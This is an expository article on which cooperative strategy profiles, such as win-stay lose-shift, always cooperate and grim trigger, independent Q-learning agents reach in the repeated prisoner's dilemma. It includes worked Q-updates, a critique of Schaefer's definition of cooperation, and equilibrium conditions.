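# Which cooperative strategy profiles independent Q-learning agents settle into in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

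## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the two Q-learners

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Q-learning, introduced in 1989, lets a program learn from experience alone how much each possible action is worth. When two Q-learning programs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and each remembers only the last round, they often end up cooperating without being programmed to. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated such pairs under 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 100 games for each. The cooperation he found took mainly three forms: both programs always cooperate, both follow the win-stay lose-shift rule, or both alternate between joint cooperation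 and joint defection. Which form a pair reaches depends on the payoffs, the weight the programs give to the future, and how they learn.

### The game and its repetition

Four letters stand for the payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Joint cooperation gives each player R, and joint defection gives each P. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The running example uses these numbers:

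| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 0.7 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 1 | P = 0.1 |

With these payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating earns a player 0.3 more if the other player cooperates and 0.1 more if the other player defects. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 0.1, while joint cooperation would give each 0.7.

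Many papers also require that 2R > T + S. Without this condition, two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn at least as much as two who always cooperated, and it would be unclear what "cooperation" should mean. The example meets the condition, since 2R is 1.4 and T + S is 1.

In a repeated game, a defection today can affect what the other player does tomorrow. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.75, as in the running example, a payoff two rounds away is multiplied by 0.5625 and one ten rounds away by about 0.056. Joint cooperation forever is then worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.75) = 2.8, and joint defection forever is worth 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. A player whose single defection led to permanent joint defection would get 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.3 instead of 2.8. Cooperation can therefore yield more than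 defection, provided that the other player responds to defection in a way that sufficiently lowers the defector's later payoffs. Joint defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of the two a pair of learners will find.

Experiments with people create the same incentive by ending the game at random. A discount factor of 0.75 becomes a 25% chance of stopping after each round, so games last four rounds on average. In both simulation studies, δ is instead a number inside the learning rule. Schaefer's main games run for a million rounds each, and those in Meylahn and Schäfer's *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) run for 200 million. Meylahn and Schäfer list δ among the settings of the algorithm, while Schaefer counts it among the parameters of the game. The arithmetic is the same either way, but a programmer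 can choose δ, which may not be possible in a market or a laboratory.

### What a Q-learner stores and how it chooses

A Q-learner with one round of memory stores eight numbers. The last round can have gone four ways, and each of these is a state. For every state the learner keeps one estimate for cooperating next and one for defecting next. A state has two letters, own move first, so DC means that the learner defected while the other player cooperated. From the other side, the same round is CD. Partway through a game the table might look like this (the numbers are invented, but of a plausible size for the running example):

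| State (last round) | Cooperate next | Defect next |
|---|---|---|
| DD | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| DC | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| CD | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| CC | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Each entry, Q(s, a), is an estimate of the learner's total discounted payoff if it takes action a in state s and then always chooses the action with the highest entry for the current state.

In each round, the learner looks up the row for the current state. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the higher number, and with probability ε it picks one of the two at random. This is called ε-greedy choice, and ε is the exploration rate. Without exploration, a learner that rates one action lower would try it again only if its estimate for the other action later fell even lower. Half of the random picks match the preferred action, so the learner takes the other action with probability ε/2. With ε = 0.1, each learner departs from its preference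 in 5% of rounds, and at least one of the two does so in 9.75% of rounds.

Papers define ε differently. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) uses it in the same way as Meylahn and Schäfer. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), ε is the total probability of choosing the less preferred action, so an ε of 0.05 there corresponds to 0.1 in the other two papers.

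### One update, with numbers

After each round the learner changes exactly one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ u + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here u is the payoff just received, and s′ is the new state, which is the pair of moves just made. max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries in the new state's row. The sum u + δ · max Q(s′, a′) is the target, a new estimate of the action's value based on the payoff just received and the best prospects from the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that a small α preserves more of past experience.

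Suppose learners A and B, with α = 0.1, both hold the table above and both cooperated last round. The greedy action for both is to cooperate again. B cooperates, but A happens to explore and defects.

A receives T = 1 and arrives in state DC, where its larger entry is 2.2. Its target is 1 + 0.75 × 2.2 = 2.65. The old estimate for defecting after CC was 2.0, which is 0.65 below the target, so the entry rises by a tenth of that gap, to 2.065. The other seven entries do not change.

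B receives S = 0 and arrives in state CD, where its larger entry is 2.1. Its target is 0 + 0.75 × 2.1 = 1.575, below the 2.3 it had stored for cooperating after CC, so that entry falls to 2.2275.

Both learners still prefer to cooperate after joint cooperation, but by a smaller margin than before, and their tables are no longer identical. If A kept having the same experience while nothing else in its table changed, the sixth such defection would lift the entry above 2.3, and A would begin to prefer defection in that state. In an actual run, however, every ordinary round of joint cooperation also changes A's estimate for cooperating, and there are many more of those rounds than of these defections.

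The target always uses the highest entry for the next state, even if the learner then explores and takes the worse action. The table therefore estimates what the learner would earn if it stopped exploring and played well from then on, while the other player still made occasional random moves.

Some papers, including Meylahn and Schäfer's, multiply the payoff u by (1 − δ) before it enters the rule. Schaefer does not, and neither do Bertrand and colleagues. The factor turns discounted totals into discounted averages, so every entry lies between S and T, and joint cooperation forever has a value of 0.7 instead of 2.8. In the running example, all entries shrink to a quarter of their size, so A's update would go from 0.5 to 0.51625 instead of from 2.0 to 2.065. If the starting values are rescaled too, no preference changes, and given the same random draws the two learners would make the same moves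 in every round. The factor does matter when comparing numbers between papers. A gap of 0.1 between two entries in Meylahn and Schäfer's units is a gap of 0.4 in Schaefer's, before any difference in payoff scaling.

Some variants do not update after every round. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the learners collect a batch of rounds first and then move each entry by the average error over the batch. Averaging smooths out accidents like A's, which turn out to matter.

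### Two separate tables, or one shared table

Two learners are independent if each has its own table and updates it from its own payoffs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this arrangement independent Q-learning. An independent learner does not model the other player as a learner. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) describes such a learner as in effect treating the other players as part of its environment. In the update rule above, B's behaviour affects A only through the payoff and the next state.

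This would be harmless if B never changed, because a fixed opponent is a fixed environment, in which Q-learning is guaranteed under mild conditions to find the best possible policy. But B is learning too. Suppose A has stored a value of 2.8 for cooperating after joint cooperation, which is correct as long as B also cooperates there. If B's preference in that state flips to defection, A's payoff for cooperating drops from 0.7 to 0, and the stored value is out of date. A corrects it only by returning to that state and cooperating again. At α = 0.1, ten such visits still leave about 35% of the weight on the old estimate, and entries that A rarely visits can stay out of date for a very long time. As A adjusts, its new behaviour also changes the values that B is trying to learn.

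The guarantee therefore no longer holds, and Schaefer remarks that no theoretical convergence result covers this case. Zhang, Yang and Başar give the same warning about independent learners in general in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but add that they often perform acceptably in practice. The lack of convergence results is why so much of the evidence on the subject comes from simulation.

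In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that their Q-learners all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the opponent's last move. Learning was harder against another Q-learner, because the opponent's behavior changed as it learned. Among the designs they tried, learners with longer histories, lookup tables rather than neural networks, and longer periods of exploration did best.

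Theorists commonly make the problem tractable in one of two ways. The first is to have the players take turns learning. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021), one player learns a best strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed, and then they swap roles. The second is self-play, studied by Bertrand and colleagues, in which both players choose from the same table, each looking up the last round from its own side. In their algorithm, A's accidental defection would change only the first player's entry in the shared table, and both players would use the updated table in the next round.

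Self-play removes an obstacle to cooperation because the players share a Q-table, so any change in preference happens to both at once. Independent learners change their preferences separately, and the first to begin cooperating after joint defection receives the sucker's payoff until the other follows. A proof that self-play leads to cooperation is therefore good evidence about which paths to cooperation exist, but it does not show that two independent learners will take them.

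### From tables to strategies

Eight numbers per learner are too many to follow for most purposes, so researchers keep only the preferred action in each row. In the table above, the preferred actions in states DD, DC, CD and CC are C, D, D and C. These four actions, written in that order as CDDC, are the learner's strategy. Four states with two possible actions each make 16 strategies, so a pair of learners has 16 × 16 = 256 possible strategy profiles. Under self-play, only the 16 profiles in which both players have the same strategy can occur.

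The shorthand does not record how far apart the two actions' Q-values are. After the accident, A's strategy is still CDDC, although the Q-value of defecting after CC has moved closer to that of cooperating. If it had become the higher of the two, the strategy would have changed to CDDD. Two pairs with the same profile can therefore develop quite differently, and Meylahn and Schäfer note that the chances of the next change depend on the exact Q-values, not the profile alone.

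Six strategies come up repeatedly. The table shows the moves that follow when both players use the same strategy and neither explores. CC means joint cooperation and DD means joint defection.

| Strategy | Letters | Starting from CC | After one player alone defects | Starting from DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | CCCC | CC forever | CC forever | CC forever |
| Always defect (ALLD) | DDDD | DD forever | DD forever | DD forever |
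| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | CDDC | CC forever | DD once, then CC forever | CC forever |
| Grim trigger | DDDC | CC forever | DD forever | DD forever |
| Tit-for-tat | DCDC | CC forever | the players take turns defecting | DD forever |
| CDDD | CDDD | DD, CC, DD, CC … | DD, CC, DD, CC … | CC, DD, CC, DD … |

Four of these pairs behave identically as long as both players cooperate. They differ in how they respond to a defection (middle column), and constant exploration produces defections frequently. ALLC ignores the defection. WSLS responds with one round of joint defection and then returns to cooperation, because it cooperates whenever both players made the same move. Grim trigger does not recover by itself. Unlike the textbook version, the version with one round of memory can return to joint cooperation if both players happen to explore at once after DD, but at ε = 0.1 the chance of that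 is one in 400 per round.

Tit-for-tat players fall into an echo, in which each keeps copying the other's last move. In the running example, each player averages 0.5 per round during the echo, compared with 0.7 for joint cooperation. Usui and Ueda use the echo to explain why tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself. A player who cooperated once would end the echo and earn more from then on. Two CDDD players average 0.4, halfway between R = 0.7 and P = 0.1.

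The names of these strategies vary between papers. WSLS is also called Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues call CDDD "lose-shift", while Meylahn and Schäfer call it "anti-grim trigger". Usui and Ueda use "anti-Grim" for a different strategy, CCCD. They also list the states in the reverse order, starting with CC, so grim trigger appears in their table as 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means cooperation.

### Two ways of writing the payoffs

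Four payoffs are more than the game needs. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every comparison between strategies as it was, so a paper can fix two of the four and vary the rest. Meylahn and Schäfer set T = 1 and S = 0 and vary R and P, as in the running example. Schaefer sets T = 1 and P = 0, and writes r for the reward from cooperation and −s for the sucker's payoff. To get from the first form to the second, subtract P from every payoff and divide by T − P:

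r = (R − P) / (T − P) = (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.667

s = (P − S) / (T − P) = (0.1 − 0) / 0.9 ≈ 0.111

With T = 1 and S = 0, the inverse formulas are R = (r + s) / (1 + s) and P = s / (1 + s), which return 0.7 and 0.1.

The first form has the advantage that P and R always lie between 0 and 1, whereas s in the second form has no upper limit. One of the laboratory games that Schaefer lists has r = 0.5 and s = 4, which becomes R = 0.9 and P = 0.8 in the first form. Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations stop at P = 0.5, so they only cover games with s up to 1.

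Comparing results across the two forms is error-prone because changing one number in the first can change both numbers in the second. If P in the running example rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while R stays at 0.7, then in Schaefer's terms the reward for cooperating together, r, falls from 0.667 to 0.625, and the loss from cooperating alone, s, rises from 0.111 to 0.25.

Geng and colleagues use a narrower family of games, the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, or r = 1 − c/b and s = c/b in Schaefer's form, so r and s always add up to 1. In the running example they add up to about 0.778, so no choice of b and c reproduces it. A condition stated in terms of c/b therefore needs restating in terms of the four payoffs before it applies to the example.

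## What it means to settle into a cooperative profile

Researchers check in three ways whether a pair of Q-learners has settled. Some let exploration decay and wait until the learners' preferences stop changing. Schaefer keeps the exploration rate constant and reads the profile from the final Q-tables after a fixed number of rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer also keep the rate constant, but measure the fraction of rounds the pair spends in each profile. The three methods can give different results for the same learners.

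### Exploration that fades away

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) let the exploration rate shrink as e^(−βt), where t is the round and β is a small positive number. Training ends when neither learner has changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at the latest. The pair then plays 1,000 more rounds without exploring or learning, and the researchers measure the cooperation rate over these rounds.

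The test comes from research on pricing algorithms, where it is usually less strict. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) requires 100,000 rounds without a change. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) requires both the preferred action and the chosen action to be stable, so exploration must have nearly stopped.

This kind of stability results partly from the exploration schedule. With the pricing paper's β of 0.000004, a learner makes about 250,000 random picks on average in an endless run, but only about 1.5 of them come after the first three million rounds. From then on, it updates only the few Q-table entries that its own play reaches, and any errors in the others are permanent.

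Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that two firms' pricing algorithms can settle on a high price because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. The same proof works for the competitive price. Convergence in this sense is therefore not evidence that the profile is an equilibrium.

### Snapshots and shares of time

Schaefer stops each game after a million rounds and records the preferred actions in both agents' final Q-tables. He then works out what the pair would do if both followed those preferences with no exploration or further learning. A profile's final-table share is the share of his 100 games that end in that profile. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 100 games has a standard error of five percentage points.

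The measure in Meylahn and Schäfer is the occupation time of a profile:

occupation time = (rounds in which the pair holds the profile) / (all rounds in the run)

They prefer it because algorithms in real use will probably keep exploring, since their surroundings change, and because the harm from a high price depends on how long firms charge it.

Suppose a pair switches back and forth between mutual win-stay lose-shift, which lasts three million rounds on average, and mutual always defect, which lasts one million. Over a long run, the occupation time of win-stay lose-shift is 75%. If a researcher stopped many such games at some late round, about 75% of the final Q-tables would encode it, although each game would show only one of the two profiles. If the games stopped early, the share would still depend on the starting Q-tables. Schaefer finds less cooperation when the starting values are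 low, so starting values can still matter after a million rounds. If exploration faded, each pair would eventually stay in one profile, and the share that stayed in the cooperative one might not be 75%.

### Why constant exploration leaves no profile permanent

In one example, learners A and B from the worked update both hold CDDC, and A defects by accident after joint cooperation. Both learners then follow CDDC, so they both defect for one round and both cooperate in the next. A then defects by accident again.

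Each of these accidents gives B the sucker's payoff and lowers its estimate for cooperating after joint cooperation (CC), from 2.3 to 2.23, 2.16, 2.10, 2.04 and, at the fifth accident, 1.98. B's estimate for defecting after CC is still 2.0, so defection now has the higher estimate, and the two agents no longer both follow win-stay lose-shift.

This sequence takes 13 rounds, and at ε = 0.1 its probability from the starting table is about one in nine million. If the tables kept returning to those values, a million rounds would probably not contain the sequence, but 200 million would contain it several times. Many other sequences also lead out of the profile.

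The agents keep having accidents because the exploration rate is constant, and the constant learning rate α gives each accident the same weight no matter how late in the run it occurs. If α shrank at a suitable rate, later accidents would count for less and less, and the Q-value estimates could converge.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that, for learners without memory, a small constant exploration rate can have a very different long-run effect from exploration that fades to nothing. In the paper's class of games, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, learners that don't explore can repeat joint cooperation forever. Learners with a constant exploration rate have a single long-run distribution over Q-tables, which concentrates on joint defection as the rate is set closer to zero. The result does not predict what learners with one round of memory do, because learners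 without memory can't respond to a defection.

### Which profiles keep coming back

Theorem 4.1 in Meylahn and Schäfer partly identifies which profiles return if none lasts. For fixed payoffs, δ and ε, there is a critical learning rate such that, for any α below it, a pair returns infinitely often to every profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to some strategy, not necessarily the one the other player holds. For example, always cooperate is a best response to grim trigger for some payoffs, and CDDD can be a best response to DCCC. So mutual always cooperate and mutual CDDD can keep recurring although neither is an equilibrium.

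The proof runs as follows.

1. Pick any two strategies, X and Y. Whatever the learners prefer, exploration gives every pair of moves a probability of at least (ε/2)² in every round. For any number of rounds K, there is therefore some chance that the first learner behaves throughout as if it held X and the second as if it held Y.
2. During those K rounds, each learner in effect faces a fixed opponent. In a fixed environment, an error bound that Beck and Srikant published in 2012 limits how far a Q-learner with a constant learning rate is likely to be from the correct values.
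3. Let D be the smallest difference between the correct values of the two actions, taken over all states and all possible opponents. Once every entry is within D/2 of its correct value, the learner prefers the right action in every state. It then holds a best response to the strategy that its opponent seemed to play. If α is small enough and K large enough, this has a positive probability.
4. The same goes for the other learner, so after K rounds the pair can hold the best responses to Y and to X. The probability has a positive lower bound that doesn't depend on the starting point. Divide an endless run into blocks of K rounds, and the event must occur in infinitely many of them.

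The critical learning rate is explicit:

α_c = 2D²(1 − δ)² / [D²(1 − δ)² + 4096δ²]

In the running example with ε = 0.1, the two actions differ in value by 0.0275 in these units against an opponent that always defects, so D is at most 0.0275 and α_c is at most about 0.00000004. The main simulations in the same paper use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2, more than two million times as large. The proof would also need blocks of over 400 million rounds, while the simulated runs last 200 million. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simulations, although profiles may well recur at much higher learning rates, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition.

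Even if the pair returns to a profile infinitely often, the share of rounds it spends there could shrink towards zero or depend on how the run began. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for a small enough α, the shares of time spent in each profile converge to one distribution that is the same from every start.

They sketch a possible proof of the conjecture that needs four technical conditions, and three of them hold. The fourth, the strong Feller property, requires the probability of landing in any given set of tables to change continuously with the current table. They say it is unclear whether this holds, but there is good reason to think it fails. A round can end in only four ways, so each pair of tables has at most four successors. A slight shift in the current entries shifts all four successors too, so the probability of hitting one exact successor can drop from a positive number to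 zero. The conjecture could still be true, since other routes to a proof exist, and they suggest that random noise in the payoffs would probably remove the difficulty. The evidence for the conjecture so far is that simulated runs from ten different starts reached nearly equal occupation times at some settings.

### Schaefer's test for cooperation

Knowing which profile a pair holds doesn't yet tell anyone whether to call it cooperative. Schaefer's Definition 1 sets two conditions, both for a pair that follows its strategies without exploring:

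- Joint defection must not be absorbing, so a pair that has just defected together must not go on doing so forever.
- From no starting state may play lead to an endless sequence in which either player gets the sucker's payoff more than half the time.

We can apply the test by drawing an arrow from each of the four states to the state that follows it. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) call this a strategy graph in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. Each state has exactly one outgoing arrow, so play always ends up in a loop. A loop of two or more states visits each of them once per cycle, so play spends at most half its time in any one state. A player can therefore be the sucker more than half the time only if play gets stuck in DC or CD. The definition is met exactly when none of DD, DC and CD has an arrow back to itself.

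Of the 16 profiles in which both players hold the same strategy, the eight whose strategy begins with D fail because both players defect again after joint defection. Two more, CDCC and CDCD, fail because a player who has exploited the other defects again, while the exploited player cooperates again. That leaves six profiles. The table gives the state that follows each state, seen from the first player's side.

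| Both play | After DD | After DC | After CD | After CC | Where play ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDDC (WSLS) | CC | DD | DD | CC | Joint cooperation |
| CCCC (ALLC) | CC | CC | CC | CC | Joint cooperation |
| CDDD | CC | DD | DD | DD | DD and CC in turn |
| CCCD | CC | CC | CC | DD | DD and CC in turn |
| CCDC | CC | CD | DC | CC | Joint cooperation, or DC and CD in turn |
| CCDD | CC | CD | DC | DD | DD and CC in turn, or DC and CD in turn |

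The definition is based on the agents' behaviour, not their incentives. Meylahn and Schäfer list only three strategies that can form an equilibrium when both players use them: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The table includes only one of these.

The criterion also has to be applied to pairs of strategies, because two strategies that each pass when both players use them can fail when paired with each other. Suppose the first player uses win-stay lose-shift and the second always cooperates. Both cooperate until the first player defects by accident and gets the temptation payoff, T. Win-stay lose-shift repeats a move that has just earned T, so the first player keeps defecting while the second keeps cooperating, and play is stuck in DC.

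### Exactly half the time

Two CCDC players who start from DC take turns exploiting each other forever. Each gets the sucker's payoff in exactly half the rounds, so the profile passes a test that rules out more than half. But in an appendix, Schaefer describes a profile as exploitative if a player repeatedly gets the sucker's payoff "at least 50% of the time". That wording would exclude CCDC and CCDD, leaving four profiles.

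Profiles in which players take turns cooperating, as in the tit-for-tat echo, can arguably be counted as cooperative because the players earn far more than they would from joint defection, though less than from joint cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer use the comparison with joint defection to justify counting a round as cooperative when only one player cooperates, in one of their measures.

The threshold of one half matters more for pairs with different strategies. For example, suppose one player always defects and the other plays win-stay lose-shift. After joint defection, the second player switches to cooperation, is exploited, and switches back to defection. This cycle repeats, so the second player is the sucker in exactly half the rounds. The pair never cooperates jointly from any starting state, and in the running example the second player averages 0.05, less than it would get from permanent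 joint defection. The pair still counts as cooperative under the wording of Definition 1, because DD is not absorbing and neither player is the sucker more than half the time.

The appendix's wording excludes this pair, and it fits the purpose better, since the definition is meant to rule out repeated exploitation. Of all 256 profiles, 108 pass under "more than half", but only 56 pass if exactly half is already too much. Schaefer reports that exploitative profiles are particularly common where the payoffs and the discount factor only just allow cooperation, so the choice of wording could change the shares measured there the most.

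### Profiles that fail although they can cooperate

Three of the failing strategies, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and DCCC, keep two players cooperating forever if they start from CC and never explore. They fail the definition because each also keeps two players defecting forever once they are in DD. The three behave very differently under constant exploration. In the next table, both players hold the strategy throughout and explore at ε = 0.1.

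| Both play | Definition 1 | Joint cooperation | Joint defection | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | passes | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| DCCC | fails | 88% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| WSLS | passes | 81.7% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| CDDD | passes | 43% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | fails | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Grim trigger | fails | 2.5% | 88% | 9.5% |

Tit-for-tat's failure seems fair. Accidents move the pair between joint cooperation, joint defection and taking turns, and in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states. Turn-taking does not cause the failure, since exactly half is allowed. Kasberger and colleagues nevertheless count tit-for-tat among the cooperative strategies their learners acquire. Once exploration has stopped, a cooperating tit-for-tat pair keeps cooperating.

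DCCC is harder to exclude. Two DCCC players return to joint cooperation immediately after a single defection, faster than two win-stay lose-shift players. They enter joint defection (DD) only if both defect by accident in the same round, and a single accidental cooperation gets them out. They also cooperate more than two win-stay lose-shift players do, but they don't meet the definition because it covers only play without accidents, where they would never leave DD once in it. Kasberger and colleagues instead group DCCC with always cooperate, provided that play starts outside DD, and report that such cases are relatively frequent.

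### Whether grim trigger should count

The argument for excluding grim trigger is that it recovers slowly from a single mistake. At an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, cooperation lasts about ten rounds, and it returns only when both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 400 more. At ε = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds but takes about 40,000 to return. The long-run share of joint cooperation is ε/4, so it falls from 2.5% to 0.25% between these two rates. Meylahn and Schäfer classify grim trigger as uncooperative because, with noise, the pair spends most of its time in joint defection.

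Grim trigger is the textbook way to sustain cooperation between self-interested players, and Kasberger and colleagues find it among the main strategies that people use to cooperate. A definition that excludes it can miss cooperation sustained by the threat of punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn find the same problem in a pricing game with three prices. They classify each equilibrium by the outcome reached from the largest connected part of its strategy graph. Of the 28 equilibria that look competitive by this standard, 27 contain a grim trigger that could sustain a higher price. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of grim trigger players ends up in joint defection from three of the four states and cooperates only from CC.

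Whether a pair of grim trigger strategies counts as cooperative depends on whether the agents are still exploring. If they are, the pair mostly defects and should be excluded. If exploration has stopped, the pair keeps cooperating if play froze in mutual cooperation (CC), and otherwise ends up defecting. Kasberger and colleagues therefore group grim trigger with always defect when play starts outside CC, and keep it separate when play starts from CC.

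Schaefer's exclusion of unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger is defensible because his learners never stop exploring. But he also gives a weaker reason, which is that he could not find a comparably clear pattern when he included them. Choosing a definition because it produces a clear pattern makes the pattern less surprising, and mutual grim trigger was not negligible in his simulations. His boundary between cooperation and defection therefore applies only to profiles that recover from joint defection, not to every profile that can sustain cooperation.

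## Win-stay lose-shift

Under win-stay lose-shift (WSLS), a player repeats its last move if its own payoff was T or R (a win) and switches if it was P or S (a loss). The player therefore cooperates only after both players made the same move, so the strategy is CDDC.

Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) became prominent through Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 paper *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. They simulated mixed populations of strategies under mutation and selection, and WSLS, which they called Pavlov, did unexpectedly well. Until then, tit-for-tat had been the main model of reciprocity because of its success in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Selection spreads successful strategies through a population, whereas a Q-learner revises a single strategy from its own experience. As Geng and colleagues point out, a strategy's success under selection doesn't establish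 that individuals can learn to cooperate from their own experience.

### One accidental defection

Two WSLS players who start from joint cooperation and never explore each earn 0.7 per round in the running example. Suppose learner A defects once by accident:

| Round | Last round (A's view) | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | D (accident) | C | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | DC | D | D | 0.1 | 0.1 |
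| 3 | DD | C | C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | CC | C | C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In round 2, A defects again because defecting earned it T, and B switches to defection because cooperating earned it S. Both earn P, so both switch to cooperation in round 3.

Over the first two rounds A earns 1.1 and B earns 0.1, compared with 1.4 each without the accident. With δ = 0.75, A gains 0.3 at once and loses 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 a round later, a net loss of 0.15. B loses 1.15. The victim therefore loses far more than the player who defected, and the deterrent is weak. The advantage of this punishment is that it ends quickly. Further accidents can prolong it, but from any of the four states the pair returns to joint cooperation after at most two rounds without an accident.

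### When defecting doesn't pay

After joint cooperation, a player who keeps cooperating earns R in this round and R in the next. A player who defects once and then follows WSLS again earns T and then P. From the third round on the two payoff streams are the same, so cooperating is better if

R + δR > T + δP, which means δ > (T − R) / (R − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from the defection, and the denominator is the loss one round later. In the running example, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and δ = 0.75 is above it.

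Usui and Ueda derive the same threshold and add the condition T + P < 2R, without which no δ below 1 can meet the threshold. This condition is stricter than the usual requirement that T + S < 2R, because P is larger than S. With T = 1, R = 0.5 and P = 0.1, for example, no discount factor makes mutual WSLS an equilibrium.

The other three states need checking too. After joint defection the other player is about to cooperate, just as after joint cooperation, so the comparison is identical. After DC or CD the other player is about to defect. Defecting as well earns P and restarts cooperation in the next round, while cooperating earns only S and delays the restart. The values in the running example, without exploration, are:

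| State | Cooperate next | Defect next | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DD | 2.8 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
| DC or CD | 1.65 | 2.2 | 0.55 |

A player who defects in every round against WSLS earns T, P, T, P and so on. This repeats the single deviation every two rounds, so it beats continued cooperation under the same condition.

Geng and colleagues report that in the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, the condition becomes δ > c / (b − c). Mutual WSLS therefore requires a benefit more than twice the cost. Their simulations use b = 5 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.25.

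### Why only three strategies qualify

For each of the 16 strategies, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players held it, solved the equations for the eight Q-values, and checked whether the solution ranked the assumed action higher in every state. Only always defect, grim trigger and WSLS passed this check for a range of discount factors δ. Always defect passes at every δ, because cooperating with a constant defector loses P − S now and gains nothing later.

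For learners that don't explore, a shorter argument gives the same three strategies. The value of an action in a given state depends only on what the other player is about to do there, so if the other player is about to make the same move in two states, the best action must be the same in both. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates after both CC and CD, because the learner cooperated in each, so the learner should act the same way after both. But a learner playing tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD. The same conflict rules out all eight strategies that respond differently to DC and CD.

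Two players who share one of the other eight strategies always intend the same move. When both intend to cooperate, cooperating earns R and leads to CC, while defecting earns T and leads to DC. Because T is larger than R, cooperating can be better only if the prospects after CC are better than those after DC. The strategy must then cooperate after CC and defect after DC, and therefore also defect after CD. If it cooperates after DD, it is WSLS, and if it defects, it is grim trigger. A strategy that never cooperates is always defect.

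*Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) covers pairs in which the two players hold different strategies. It uses computer algebra to repeat the calculation for all 256 profiles, with 16 equations for each, and finds no further equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither result covers strategies that randomise.

In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) proves that all three equilibria persist when learners remember more rounds, although longer memory also allows new ones. Ueda also notes that, unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each strategy must be optimal after every history, including histories that the two strategies alone would never produce. This matters in practice for Q-learners because exploration takes them to all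 four states.

### How grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ

WSLS, grim trigger and tit-for-tat all cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Their responses to DC and DD determine how much one accident lowers the players' payoffs. The next table gives the discounted total payoffs from the round of A's accident onwards, assuming no further accidents. Without the accident, each player would get 2.8.

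| Both play | Moves after the accident | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | Joint defection once, then joint cooperation | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Grim trigger | Joint defection forever | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent. A loses 1.5 by defecting, ten times as much as under WSLS. Grim trigger therefore has a weaker equilibrium condition, δ > (T − R) / (T − P), which is δ > 0.333 in the running example. For δ between 0.333 and 0.5, grim trigger can support cooperation but WSLS cannot. In a donation game with b = 2c, WSLS is never an equilibrium, while grim trigger needs only δ > 0.5. However, one error under grim trigger ends cooperation for both players.

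Tit-for-tat has a different problem, which is that its players have a reason to abandon it. In the running example, the player due to defect next gets 2.29 by continuing the echo and 2.8 by cooperating from then on. Always cooperating is therefore the best reply to tit-for-tat.

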